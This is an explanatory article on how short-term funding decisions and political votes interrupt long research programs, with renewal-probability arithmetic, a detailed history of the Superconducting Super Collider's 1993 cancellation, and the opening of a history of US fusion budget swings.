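# Funding volatility and political cancellation of long research programs

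## Why long programs depend on short funding decisions

Funding volatility is the tendency of research funding to rise, fall or stop for reasons that have little to do with the research itself. Political cancellation is its most drastic form in government, in which elected officials end a program before it is finished. Both most affect work that takes ten years or more, such as building a particle accelerator or developing a fusion reactor, because funders rarely commit the whole sum at the start. Legislatures usually vote one year's money at a time, agencies and foundations make grants for a few years, and companies set annual budgets that they can change midyear. A twelve-year program therefore needs repeated approval, often from people who had no part in the early decisions. The US Congress funded the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator in Texas, one year at a time until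 it voted in 1993 to stop.

Programs lose funding in different ways. An interruption is any unplanned loss of funding, which may be temporary, that stops or sharply slows work before anyone has reached its goal or abandoned it on its merits. A cancellation is a decision to end a program permanently ahead of schedule. A funding gap is the time between one grant or contract and the next, and a laboratory with savings can often bridge a short one.

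In a stretch-out, the payer keeps the program but spreads it over more years to lower each year's bill. This usually raises the total cost, since the program has to pay for salaries and buildings for longer. Stretch-outs happen even when budgets are growing. CBO, the budget office of the US Congress, examined 40 weapons systems over 1983 to 1987, when Congress appropriated 73 percent more for weapons procurement, after inflation, than in the previous five years. Stretch-outs were still common, although managers had generally planned on higher rates of production. A study by the Air Force's Systems Command, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine, found that technical problems were the most frequent cause of trouble in its programs before 1970, but program instability overtook them in the 1970s. Budgets had fallen short of optimistic plans, and the Air Force often responded by buying fewer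 weapons and taking longer over them. By then, developing a system typically took 11.5 years, almost double the time of the 1950s and 1960s, which left more years in which a budget could fall short.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Groups in the field follow research agendas, which are sets of connected problems that take several years to work on. Much of their money comes from a few philanthropic donors and AI companies, so their risk of interruption depends partly on how those donors and companies commit money.

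### Who commits the money, and who can take it back

In the United States, Congress funds a program in two steps. It first passes an authorization, a law that creates or continues the program and approves spending on it but provides no money. It then provides the money through an appropriation, a legislature's grant for a fixed period, usually one year. *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* (Heniff, 2006) traces this procedure to the rules of the House and the Senate. The Constitution requires only the appropriation, without which no money may leave the Treasury. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) explains that Congress can therefore set the terms of an appropriation or deny it outright. Even a program authorized for ten years gets no new money if Congress passes no appropriation, so it can lose its funding without anyone voting against it.

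Congress takes up the regular appropriation acts every year, according to the *Budget Glossary* (2005) from GAO, Congress's audit office. If it has not finished by the start of the fiscal year, it may pass a continuing resolution, which provides temporary funding that can last only weeks. President Trump signed one on September 2, 2026 that funds federal agencies at their 2026 levels until December 11, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). That covers about ten weeks of the fiscal year that began on October 1. The Senate passed it by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48.

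Congress can choose to commit money for longer than a year. The same GAO (2005) glossary distinguishes one-year, multiple-year and no-year spending authority. Weapons also fall under a "full funding" policy, under which Congress approves the whole cost of an item at once rather than in annual portions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Procurement*, opponents of annual portions believed that these could make total costs harder for Congress to understand and track. This weakens the common argument that yearly payment keeps the legislature in control, because a legislature that approves one portion at a time may lose track of the total cost.

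A mission agency funds research that serves a government task such as defense or energy, while a research council funds proposals across the sciences, mostly on the judgment of other scientists. Either may sign a grant for three or five years, but it generally pays from appropriations that the legislature must renew, so the grantee depends on both the funder and the legislature. An agency can also end a grant without the legislature. Under the current US rule, as reproduced in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, it may do so, as far as the law allows, if the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities."

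The second Trump administration read the clause on agency priorities as covering priorities it adopted after a grant was awarded, and agencies used the clause to end billions of dollars' worth of grants. On July 17, 2026, a federal district court in Massachusetts rejected that reading in a case brought by several states and the District of Columbia, according to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers. The National Law Review advised grantees to watch for an appeal.

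The administration had by then proposed to rewrite the clause. Its draft of May 29, 2026 would let an agency end or suspend an award whenever the agency determines that doing so is in its interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Senior appointees would also check discretionary awards against the President's policy priorities before agencies issue them. Congress used the September stopgap to bar the White House budget office from finalizing the rule through December 11, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). Litigation and rulemaking have yet to settle how firmly a four-year federal grant promises four years of money.

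A philanthropic donor answers to far fewer people. A foundation's board, or one wealthy person, typically makes grants of one to three years and can end support by declining the next application, without a public vote and often without publishing a reason. Money under a signed grant is fairly safe while the donor stays solvent, but the donor has no obligation to renew the grant, and a grantee with a single donor has no second legislature or agency to appeal to. The grantee relies for protection on its runway, the number of months its reserves would last at its present rate of spending. Young companies face the same risk. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) quotes a partner at the venture-capital firm Sequoia who warned in October 2008 that any company without at least a year of cash was in trouble.

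Researchers at a company are employees, usually funded from the company's budget rather than by a grant. Management sets that budget, commonly once a year, and can move the team to other work or dismiss it in between. A salaried post may end with only weeks of notice, though it looks more permanent than a two-year grant. The company keeps the equipment and data when the researchers leave.

### The arithmetic of renewal

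Suppose a program has the same probability *p* of passing each renewal, regardless of earlier decisions. Its chance of passing *n* renewals in a row is then *pⁿ*. With a 90 percent chance of renewal each year, a program has about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten annual decisions. With a 95 percent chance each year, it has about a 60 percent chance.

The length of each grant affects the result because it determines how many funding decisions a program faces. After the initial award, a twelve-year program faces two renewals if its grants last four years and eleven if they last one year.

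| Chance of passing each renewal | Four-year grants (2 renewals) | Two-year grants (5 renewals) | Yearly grants (11 renewals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 98% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

A study by Christopher Berry and William Howell, political scientists at the University of Chicago, gives some evidence of which row is realistic. They examined all 2,059 federal programs that Congress established between 1971 and 2003. In each of a program's first ten years, there was a 4 to 5 percent chance that Congress would alter or end it, and a 1 percent chance that Congress would end it outright, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. At those rates, about 90 percent of programs would still be running after ten years, but only 60 to 66 percent would be running unaltered. These were federal programs of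 every kind, though, and a single research project is smaller and can lose all its money while the program it belongs to continues.

The simple formula underestimates the survival chances of a program that has already lasted, because it wrongly assumes that each decision is independent of the others. Programs differ in how secure their funding is. If half of them have a sponsor who always renews and the other half have one who renews four times in five, the average chance of passing the first decision is still 90 percent, but 55 percent of the programs survive ten decisions instead of 35 percent. This is because most of the less secure programs are canceled early, and those that remain are mostly ones whose sponsors always renew. Berry and Howell also found that programs become harder to change after roughly a decade, when interest groups and officials have had time to gather around them.

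Assuming that programs lose funding independently can greatly understate the risk to a whole field. If five programs each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing their money in a given year, all five lose it in the same year once in 100,000 years on average. If one election or one donor decides the funding for all five, that happens once in ten years. Berry and Howell found this kind of clustering in program terminations, which rose in the first year of the Reagan administration and again with the new conservative majority of the 1990s. They estimate that when a previous majority loses 10 percent of its seats, spending on programs declines by around 4 percent.

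Funders' decisions also depend on what they expect other funders to do. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf model venture investors who fund a firm one period at a time. Each investor sees a public signal of whether others will invest in the next period, and good or bad funding conditions tend to persist. An investor who expects the others not to invest also holds back, because money spent on a firm that cannot finish is lost. The model concerns profit-seeking investors, but a donor who expects no one else to pay for the later stages of a project has a similar reason not to give.

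The other assumption, that a rare large decision passes as often as a frequent small one, may be wrong. A four-year renewal asks for four times the money and invites closer scrutiny, and four years of changes in politics and personnel may affect it at once. If it carries the full risk of four yearly decisions, it passes with probability 0.66, and the twelve-year program survives its two renewals with probability 0.43. That is still higher than the yearly program's 0.31, because the last four-year grant avoids three yearly votes. The advantage disappears only if the pass rate for large decisions falls to 56 percent. The pass rate could also go up, because a grantee with four years of results has more to show than one with ten months of them.

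This calculation assumes that a four-year grant removes the funding decisions in between. If an agency can end the grant when its priorities change, or if Congress must appropriate each year's portion, the result for the twelve-year program is closer to the one in the yearly column, despite the grant's nominal length. The formula also leaves out changes short of cancellation, although by Berry and Howell's figures, Congress alters young programs three or four times as often as it ends them.

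### When stopping is the right decision

A program's probability of survival doesn't measure whether it deserved to survive. People who write about lost programs often confuse whether someone interrupted the work with whether stopping it was a mistake. An election may cut off a program that was making no progress, with little loss to the public, while reviewers may assess another program's results honestly and still be wrong to end it.

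Funders have a good reason to keep their commitments short. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, argue that people can learn the potential of a very new technology only through a series of investments, each of which gives them more information, and that most new ventures fail completely. A funder who can't withdraw early has to pay the full cost of every failure.

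Suppose a research program has two stages that cost $10 million each. The first stage has an even chance of showing that the idea is unworkable. If the idea works, completing the second stage yields something worth $36 million. A funder who must pay for both stages regardless spends $20 million for an average return of $18 million, a loss of $2 million. A funder who can stop after bad results spends an average of $15 million for the same return, a gain of $3 million. But if the second stage loses its funding in a quarter of the cases where the first stage succeeds, that gain becomes an average loss of $250,000, and a funder who foresees this would not start the program.

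The option to stop a program early can make it worth starting, but not if funders are likely to stop it for reasons unrelated to its progress. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf use the term "financing risk" for the danger that later funders will stay away even though a project's prospects have not changed. Longer commitments, with more money up front, protect against this risk but give up the option to quit. A contract that promised money only when the work was going well would solve the problem, but no one can write down every contingency in advance. In their model, financing risk hurts the most innovative projects most, because the option to quit is worth most for them.

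Some public funders try to base decisions to end projects on merit. ARPA-E, the US Energy Department's agency for high-risk energy research, has program directors on renewable three-year terms. According to the National Academies, the law authorizes and requires them to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, used the agency's internal data to study how staff use their powers to abandon, shrink or extend projects. Staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up at a similar size without a cut. The comparison alone does not show whether this was because staff had correctly identified weak projects or because the cuts themselves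 did damage.

Elsewhere in the same department, the reasons are less clear. According to GAO, its Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations had committed over $18 billion to about 100 projects by November 2025, and 35 of them faced termination. The office had a procedure for judging projects in phases, with independent assessments at key points to reduce its own biases. Between January and June 2025, its staff fell by 85 percent, from 285 people to about 40, and everyone who carried out those assessments left. Some of the 35 projects may well have deserved to end, but the count does not show which ones, and the people best placed to judge were no longer there.

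A fair test of why a program was stopped is whether the same results would have won renewal if the funder's politics, finances and mission had not changed. If they would have, the funder interrupted the program, whereas if the funder stopped it because of poor results, it ended the program on its merits, rightly or wrongly. This test is hard to apply to long programs because many of their early results are neither good nor bad, and someone deciding on renewal in the fourth year can be unable to tell a slow program from a hopeless one. In one of Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's illustrations, a firm has a one-in-three chance each period of needing more money before anyone can tell whether it will succeed, and after five periods only 0.4 percent of such firms remain undecided. If that chance were 90 percent a year, as might suit a difficult scientific problem, about a third would still be undecided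 after ten years.

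## How yearly votes in Congress ended the Superconducting Super Collider

Physicists designed the Superconducting Super Collider to find out why elementary particles have mass. They suspected the answer involved an undiscovered particle, the Higgs boson, but nobody knew how heavy it was, so they wanted a machine that could find it, or whatever took its place, over a wide range of energies. Two beams of protons would have circled in opposite directions through a 54-mile tunnel in Ellis County, Texas, and collided at 40 trillion electron volts (TeV). That was more than 20 times the energy of the Tevatron, the accelerator at Fermilab in Illinois, according to *A bridge too far* by the physicist and historian Michael Riordan (2016). About 10,000 superconducting magnets, cooled to near absolute zero, would have steered and focused the beams.

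### How the cost doubled

GAO audited the collider for years in a series of reports and testimonies titled *Federal Research*. In 1987, the Department of Energy told Congress that the machine would cost $5.3 billion and start up after construction ended in 1996, according to testimony that Rezendes (1993), the director of GAO's energy and science work, gave to a House subcommittee.

Congress at first paid only for research. One year it approved $25 million but removed the $10 million that the Department of Energy wanted for construction, as Charles reported in *Energy Dept. Faces Battle on SSC*. The department then asked for $363 million. Congress provided $98 million, again with nothing for construction, and the department, which had not yet started building, moved the completion date back two years, as Mervis reported in *SSC Faces Uphill Battle For Funds*.

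Slow funding explains only part of the next cost increase. Late in 1989, the designers found that they needed roughly $2 billion more to reduce the risk that the machine would fall short of its planned collision rate. Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of the Stanford accelerator laboratory SLAC, wanted to lower the energy from 40 TeV to 35 TeV to save hundreds of millions of dollars. Riordan writes that nearly everyone else insisted on 40 TeV, and a panel of physicists unanimously endorsed that energy in 1990. In January 1991, the Department of Energy put the total cost at $8.25 billion and the completion date at 1999.

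The new estimate came with a yearly funding plan, and Congress provided less than the plan required. Over fiscal years 1992 and 1993, the collider received $182 million less than the department had requested, a shortfall of 16 percent, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1993). In 1992, the House Appropriations Committee recommended $483.7 million instead of $650 million. The committee blamed severe budget limits but acknowledged in its report that a cut of this size would hurt both the final cost and the schedule, according to Physics Today's *Victim of House Budget Balancing War, SSC Now Faces Uncertain Fate* (1992).

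The extra cost of a stretch-out depends on fixed costs such as salaries and buildings. Let *W* be the cost of the remaining construction, *F* the fixed cost of each year and *B* the yearly budget. Each year, *B* − *F* is left for construction, so finishing the project takes *W*/(*B* − *F*) years and costs *WB*/(*B* − *F*). Suppose $4 billion of construction remains and the fixed cost is $300 million a year.

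| Yearly budget | Left for construction | Years to finish | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 million | $500 million | 8 | $6.4 billion |
| $600 million | $300 million | 13 | $8 billion |
| $400 million | $100 million | 40 | $16 billion |

In this example, cutting the budget by a quarter raises the total by a quarter, and halving it raises the total by 150 percent. Inflation raises both totals further.

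Delays and smaller yearly budgets raised the collider's estimated total cost. The Department of Energy estimated that each year of delay would cost about $400 million. In fiscal 1993, Congress gave the project $133 million less than planned. According to GAO, this would add $200 million to the total cost and delay completion by six months unless Congress made up the difference the following year. The collider laboratory calculated that with federal funding of $650 million a year, it would need 18 more months and another $570 million. It calculated that at $550 million a year it could never finish, because overhead and inflation would use up most of the money after 2000. A department official objected that both calculations assumed the laboratory would not change how it built the collider. He told GAO that managers who knew less money was coming could rearrange the work to some extent.

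The largest stretch-out came from the White House. In April 1993, President Clinton requested $640 million for the next fiscal year but planned to spend only $551 million to $591 million in each of the three years after that, when construction was supposed to peak. The Department of Energy's *FY 1994 Congressional Budget Request* estimated that this would cause a three-year delay and add $2 billion in costs, give or take 20 percent. Rezendes used the low end, $1.6 billion. He added it to the $8.25 billion and to $1.2 billion that the department had left out, mostly for the detectors and for running the smaller accelerators before the main ring was ready, for a total of more than $11 billion.

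On these figures, the 1993 stretch-out accounts for 28 to 45 percent of the increase since 1987, depending on where in the department's range the true cost lay and whether the 1987 estimate had left out the same items. Earlier delays must also have added to the increase. Most of the rest came from a first estimate that was too low and a design that physicists chose not to shrink. Even the stretched-out plan assumed that a later Congress would pay whatever the project needed from 1999 onward. Rezendes warned that if the limits stayed in place, costs might rise indefinitely and the builders might never finish.

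### Missing accounts and missing partners

Congress could not reliably tell how much of the cost growth it had caused, because the contractor couldn't tell either. In January 1989, Universities Research Association, a nonprofit group of 79 universities, won the contract to build and run the laboratory. The contract required a cost and schedule control system, which compares what a project has spent with the value of the work it has finished. GAO gave the example of a contractor who plans to dig 10,000 feet of tunnel in a month for $10 million but digs 7,000 feet and spends $8 million. The finished work was budgeted at $7 million, so the contractor is $3 million behind schedule and $1 million over budget.

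The association gave the system low priority. It sent the department its first complete report in January 1993, four years into the contract, with a warning that the numbers were too inaccurate to use. Its accounts showed net savings of $2.1 million, but GAO found a deficit of $19.9 million after including cost increases the association already knew about. The association had also awarded two magnet contracts in July 1991 for $117 million more than the estimate. It expected competition between suppliers to recover the money later and did not begin to record the increase until April 1993.

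Some subcontractors did have working systems. At GAO's request, the department analyzed the reports of the main construction subcontractor, which was 19 percent behind schedule and 51 percent over budget. If the trend continued, the subcontractor would spend $630 million more than its $1.25 billion estimate. The department cautioned that trends so early in a project could be misleading. It also reported that a test of a string of superconducting magnets had succeeded six weeks ahead of schedule, and that contracts for more than half of the main tunnel had come in within the estimate. But the tunnel's final cost could still exceed the contract prices, and without the control system the department could not prove that its optimism was justified.

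Foreign governments were supposed to contribute $1.7 billion. GAO's *Federal Research* (December 1992) reported that by the end of fiscal 1992 the Department of Energy had about $15 million in pledges, labor and materials from India, Russia and China. In January 1993, the Secretary of Energy told Congress that he was confident of only $400 million by 1999. Congress would have to cover the remaining $1.3 billion in addition to the cost of the stretch-out.

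Most of the foreign money would have had to come from Japan. Riordan describes White House memos from early 1993, made public in 2014, about a proposed letter from Clinton asking the Japanese prime minister for $1 billion. The National Security Council objected strongly because the letter might suggest that the United States cared more about the collider than about Japanese aid to Russia, and Clinton never sent it.

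Other governments had their own reasons not to contribute. The Reagan administration had launched the collider to restore American leadership in particle physics, which left foreign countries as junior partners. By mid-1992, contributors would also have been funding a machine that one chamber of Congress had just voted to end. The same kind of risk deters venture investors in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model. Opponents in the House cited the lack of foreign money as a reason to stop funding the collider.

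### From 331 votes in favor to 282 against

| Date | Chamber | Votes for the collider | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | House | 331 | 92 |
| June 1992 | House | 181 | 232 |
| August 1992 | Senate | 62 | 32 |
| June 1993 | House | 150 | 280 |
| September 1993 | Senate | 57 | 42 |
| October 1993 | House | 143 | 282 |

The project looked safe for some time after the 1989 vote. In May 1991, after the official cost estimate had risen to $8.25 billion, the Los Angeles Times (1991) wrote that the project might have developed "an all-but-unstoppable momentum." Some members of Congress already doubted the official figure because an internal estimate from the previous autumn was $11.8 billion. The House still voted that year to keep the collider, by a margin of 87 votes.

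The House reversed its support for the collider on June 17, 1992. Opponents had counted fewer than 200 votes days earlier, but they won with 232. A constitutional amendment to require a balanced federal budget had just fallen nine votes short in the House. Joe Barton, whose district included the collider, was one of the leaders of the campaign for that amendment. The energy bill was the first appropriation bill to come up afterward, and the collider was its most conspicuous item. Leon Panetta, the chairman of the House Budget Committee, who voted against the project, told Physics Today that members wanted to show they could deal with the deficit without a constitutional amendment.

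The full House had voted to stop construction, but in August the Senate approved $550 million for the collider. Members from both chambers then negotiated a common bill, and the chairmen on both sides supported the project. They split the difference between the Senate's figure and the $483 million that the House committee had first recommended, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). The resulting $517 million left the project $133 million short for the year.

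The same sequence began again in 1993. On June 24 the House voted 280 to 150 to end the project, according to *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993), from the American Institute of Physics (AIP) science policy bulletin. On September 30 the Senate voted to provide the full $640 million, though ten more senators opposed the collider than the year before, according to AIP's *Back from the Precipice* (1993). The House and Senate negotiators, who all favored the project, kept its opponents out of the talks and restored the whole amount.

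This time the House refused to go along. On October 19, it rejected the supporters' procedural motion by 264 votes to 159, then voted 282 to 143 to instruct its negotiators to terminate the collider, as AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993) reported. The negotiators gave in two days later. The Senate passed the final bill by 89 votes to 11, and the $640 million meant for construction went to shutting down the project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton*. By then the United States and Texas had together spent about $2 billion on it.

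The Senate had kept the collider going for an extra year, but it could not keep funding the project against a growing House majority, and its attempt to do so created a new grievance. Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican who helped lead the opposition, told members before the October vote that they were deciding whether to let a few negotiators overrule them. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993), published days after the cancellation, suggested that the supporters may have lost their last chance of a compromise by refusing to share the negotiations.

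### Why $2 billion did not protect it

In April 1992, ten weeks before the House voted to kill the collider, GAO testified that Congress would be more likely to continue funding it as investment increased and construction advanced, even if costs rose and other countries did not help. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), the abstract of this testimony, therefore urged Congress to get the problems fixed and the foreign commitments signed early, while it could still make funding conditional on them.

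The cost of finishing the collider rose even as Congress spent money on it, although GAO's reasoning depended on spending bringing the project closer to completion. In 1987, the estimated cost was $5.3 billion. By October 1993, Congress had spent about $2 billion and the collider was about one-fifth complete, but finishing it would take more than $9 billion more, because the estimate had risen faster than the builders could spend. A member who considered only the remaining cost therefore had a stronger reason to stop in 1993 than at any time before.

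The 1992 election also brought more than 100 new members into the House, many of whom had promised to cut spending. In July 1993, a Democratic leader who supported the collider complained that these members were not committed to completing it, even with $2 billion already spent on it, according to AIP's *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993). In what AIP called the key House vote, 81 of the 113 new members who took part voted against the collider.

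The House would have voted to end the collider in 1993 even without its newcomers. In both the June and October votes, about 200 of some 315 returning members, or 63 to 64 percent, opposed it. In June 1992, 56 percent of the previous House had voted to end it, so opposition had probably grown among the experienced members too.

Spending can protect a project by giving many members of Congress something to lose, but the collider's spending did this poorly. By 1991, the department had awarded 8,500 contracts in 43 states, but they totaled little more than $100 million, an average of about $12,000 each. The large construction contracts that followed were largely in Texas, with magnet factories in a few other states. A spokesman for the laboratory told AIP that the collider was big enough to be visible but did not support enough jobs around the country to outweigh the wish to cancel it.

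### The space station and the Large Hadron Collider

The House voted 216 to 215 to keep the space station in June 1993, the day before it voted against the collider. The station had a worse record on cost. When President Reagan announced it in 1984, NASA expected development to cost $8 billion. The estimate later passed $35 billion despite several design reductions, and President Clinton then ordered a smaller version, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993).

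Jobs and White House lobbying helped the station. Its contractors employed far more people than the collider's did, and in more places, with over 4,000 in California alone. The delegations from Alabama, Florida and Texas supported it almost unanimously. NASA's administrator made more than 100 telephone calls to undecided members in the 36 hours before the vote, and Vice President Gore went to the Capitol to talk to about two dozen of them. Accounts of Clinton's efforts for the collider range from a moderate push to almost nothing.

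A one-vote margin is weak evidence for why the station survived and the collider did not, since one member switching sides would have defeated the station too. Jobs did not persuade everyone either, as 18 of California's 52 representatives voted to end the station. The station would also have had another chance if it had lost, because the vote concerned only its authorization. The House voted on its funding five days later and approved it by 220 to 196.

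The station's history after it survived 1993 fits GAO's prediction much better than the collider's does. Spending can build support over time if a program lasts long enough. Opponents tried again to cancel the station in 1994, when NASA had spent $11.4 billion and nothing was yet under construction, and lost 278 to 155 (Los Angeles Times, 1994). *Space station survives House vote* (Government Executive, 1998) reported that they lost 323 to 109 in 1998, although costs were still rising and Russia, by then a partner, was in financial trouble.

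During the same years, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was planning a rival to the Super Collider called the Large Hadron Collider. It was to reach 14 TeV in a 27-kilometer tunnel that CERN was already building for an earlier accelerator. Congress knew about this alternative, since CBO's *Risks and Benefits of Building the SSC* (1988) had listed joining the European project among its options.

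Europe's Large Hadron Collider also ran over budget. Its estimated cost rose by over 50 percent, from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. The Super Collider's estimate had risen by about a third between the department's 1991 figure and the last one, but most of the work still remained. Riordan writes that the Large Hadron Collider cost close to $10 billion, including labor and donated equipment. It also had a serious accident in 2008, when dozens of its magnets suddenly stopped superconducting.

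Riordan attributes the Large Hadron Collider's survival largely to how CERN is governed. A council of representatives from the member states' ministries oversees the laboratory and usually decides by consensus. The council dealt with a large cost overrun that came to light in 2001. No legislature voted each year on whether to stop the machine, and none could summon CERN's director to testify under oath, as Congress did with the Super Collider's director.

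The council had also been harder to convince at first. It had to consider the effects on other European science, and it withheld approval until CERN obtained contributions from countries outside its membership, including Japan, Russia, India and the United States. When it approved the project in 1996, more than 20 nations had made firm commitments. Congress had approved construction first and then waited for partners, most of whom never came. American scientists who feared for their own budgets had no similar council to turn to, so they took their objections to newspapers and congressional hearings.

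CERN also benefited from building at an existing site. It reused tunnels and smaller accelerators, and its experienced staff could work on other projects during a delay. In Texas, the project had to pay for a new laboratory and a new organization at the same time.

### Competing explanations

Riordan concludes that the collider was too large and too expensive for any single country to pursue mainly by itself. He thinks a machine with half the energy, or an extension of Fermilab, would probably have survived and found the Higgs boson. He and his co-authors estimate that building in Texas instead of at Fermilab added about $2 billion. Official estimates ranged from $495 million to $1.03 billion but did not count the value of Fermilab's existing staff. Saving even $2 billion would have left the last cost estimate above $9 billion, so a better site alone would not have solved the problem.

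The case for a smaller machine is stronger, but it relies on hindsight, because few physicists in the 1980s expected the Higgs boson to be as light as it turned out to be. The space station is also an awkward comparison for Riordan's argument, since the United States led that project and paid even more for it. But the station had foreign partners and more industry support than particle physicists could match.

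Poor management damaged the collider's reputation. John Dingell, who chaired the House committee investigating it, ranked it among the worst cases of contract mismanagement he and his colleagues had seen. But opposition in the House barely grew after his hearing on June 30, 1993. Six days earlier, 280 members had voted against the project, and 282 did so in October. Earlier GAO reports may have swayed more members, though the House had already turned against the collider before the most damaging ones appeared.

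The project's size also caused some of its management problems. Riordan argues that no government could simply have handed a new project worth over $5 billion to an existing laboratory, so the Department of Energy had to invite bids from the states. The new site then needed engineers quickly, and many came from the shrinking defense industry and clashed with the physicists over how to run the work. John Rees, a physicist from SLAC who became project manager in 1992, got a control system running, but by then Congress had come to see the project as out of control.

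The deficit best explains the timing. The official cost estimate was $8.25 billion both when the House voted to keep the collider in 1991 and when it voted to kill it in 1992. Between those votes, the budget amendment failed, in an election year with a weak economy. The end of the Cold War had also weakened the argument that the country needed to lead in every science. Yet the collider's $640 million was about 0.2 percent of the deficit, which was around $300 billion. Members who wanted to show thrift chose to cut a project with few jobs outside Texas, little foreign money and accounts that nobody could defend.

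Critics also had a serious case on the merits, though hardly any of them disputed the physics. "It simply is not affordable science," Boehlert told the House. Finishing the machine would cost more than $9 billion, and running it would cost another $380 million a year, by GAO's 1992 estimate. The collider was already taking money from other physicists. In 1991, a government advisory panel considered what would happen if the department cut its particle physics budget by 10 percent while protecting the collider. Fermilab would lose 9 percent of its operating budget and university groups about 6 percent, according to Physics Today. The panel still ranked the collider first.

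Physicists discovered the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider in 2012, running it at about half of its design energy, which supports the critics' view that the United States did not need to build the larger Super Collider. Supporters can answer that the Super Collider was due in 1999, or about 2003 after the stretch-out, and might have led to the discovery years earlier. No one knows what physicists would have found with it at 40 TeV.

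A vote counts as interrupting a project if the same results would have won renewal had the politics not changed. By that test, the 1992 vote was an attempt to interrupt the project, because the House had accepted the same cost estimate a year before. The 1993 decision is harder to classify. The estimate was then above $11 billion and the accounts were unreliable, so a fair reviewer might have refused to continue even with no deficit to worry about. But at least $1.6 billion of that estimate came from the government's plan to pay more slowly, so the funding limits were partly responsible for the evidence against the project.

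### The shutdown

The conference agreement offered full-time employees up to 90 days of termination pay. The cancellation affected roughly 15,000 jobs across the country, including jobs at suppliers, according to AIP's *It's Over* (1993). Physicists at Harvard and elsewhere lost research they had planned around the machine, The Harvard Crimson reported.

Crews had dug nearly 15 miles of the main tunnel. The department had to study the environmental effects of closing the site and find uses for its equipment. The shutdown also led to disputes over money. GAO's *Federal Research* (April 1994) concluded that the department had no justification for spending more than Congress had already provided for the closure. The building where technicians had wound the superconducting magnets was still standing after 2012, and the American Physical Society's history *October 1993* shows its interior then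 and now. With the Texas project gone, CERN's machine was the only remaining candidate for a new high-energy proton collider.

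## How rising and falling budgets interrupted fusion energy research

Congress has funded fusion energy research every year since 1951, and its committees kept endorsing the goal even while they cut the budget. But between 1986 and 1998, the United States shut down one large device before its first experiment, dropped two others before construction, closed its most powerful one early, and left an international project it had helped start.

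Fusion joins the nuclei of light atoms and releases energy. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and it must reach about 100 million degrees Celsius, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026). At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. Contact with a solid wall would cool the plasma and damage the wall, so magnetic fusion holds the plasma in place with magnetic fields, most often in a doughnut-shaped device called a tokamak. Researchers measure progress by Q, the fusion power produced divided by the power used to heat the plasma. Q is 1 at breakeven, and a power plant would need a Q above 10. At ignition, the plasma keeps itself hot without outside heating.

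Nearly every advance in fusion research has required a larger device than the last. A flat budget can therefore keep laboratories open for decades without paying for the next device.

### Growth after the oil crisis

Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, lists what Congress gave magnetic fusion in each year from 1951 to 2000.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | In 2000 dollars |
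|---|---|---|
| 1973 | $40 million | $144 million |
| 1977 | $312 million | $815 million |
| 1984 | $471 million | $739 million |
| 1990 | $331 million | $423 million |
| 1991 | $275 million | $336 million |
| 1995 | $373 million | $411 million |
| 1996 | $244 million | $263 million |
| 1999 | $230 million | $235 million |

*Starpower*, a 1987 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives somewhat higher figures for the mid-1970s but shows the same trend. Without adjusting for inflation, the budget grew until 1984, but in constant dollars it peaked in 1977 and had fallen 9 percent by 1984.

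Fusion budgets began to rise with the oil crisis of 1973. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the program, asked fusion scientists what they could deliver and by when. Robert Conn, a fusion engineer who later advised the government on the program, describes the result in *Reflections on Fusion’s History and Implications for Fusion’s Future* (1999). At a meeting in the last days of 1974, the commission wanted a major machine that could show fusion's potential for no more than $100 million. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had studied a tokamak that aimed at ignition, but it would have cost far more. Princeton offered a cheaper design that aimed only at breakeven, so the price limit lowered the scientific goal before construction began. Princeton's design became the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, which began operating in late 1982 and cost more than $300 million after years of high inflation.

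In 1976 the fusion program's new parent agency, the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration, published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. The plan described five possible paces, called Logics, for different levels of funding. Each of the four faster ones led to a demonstration reactor, which would produce electricity and show that companies could build commercial plants. The planners offered a choice because the need for fusion, its priority and its funding were "finally decided by others."

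| Pace | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978 (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I, level research effort | Possibly never | Not given |
| Logic II, moderate expansion | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III, aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV, accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V, maximum effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Like most stretched-out programs, Logic II would have cost more in total than the faster Logic III, but much less per year. In 1982 it would have required $403 million, against $755 million for Logic III. The administration chose a slower pace than the aggressive plan proposed. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy called the delay unacceptable and added money, and the fiscal 1977 appropriation was 8 percent above the request.

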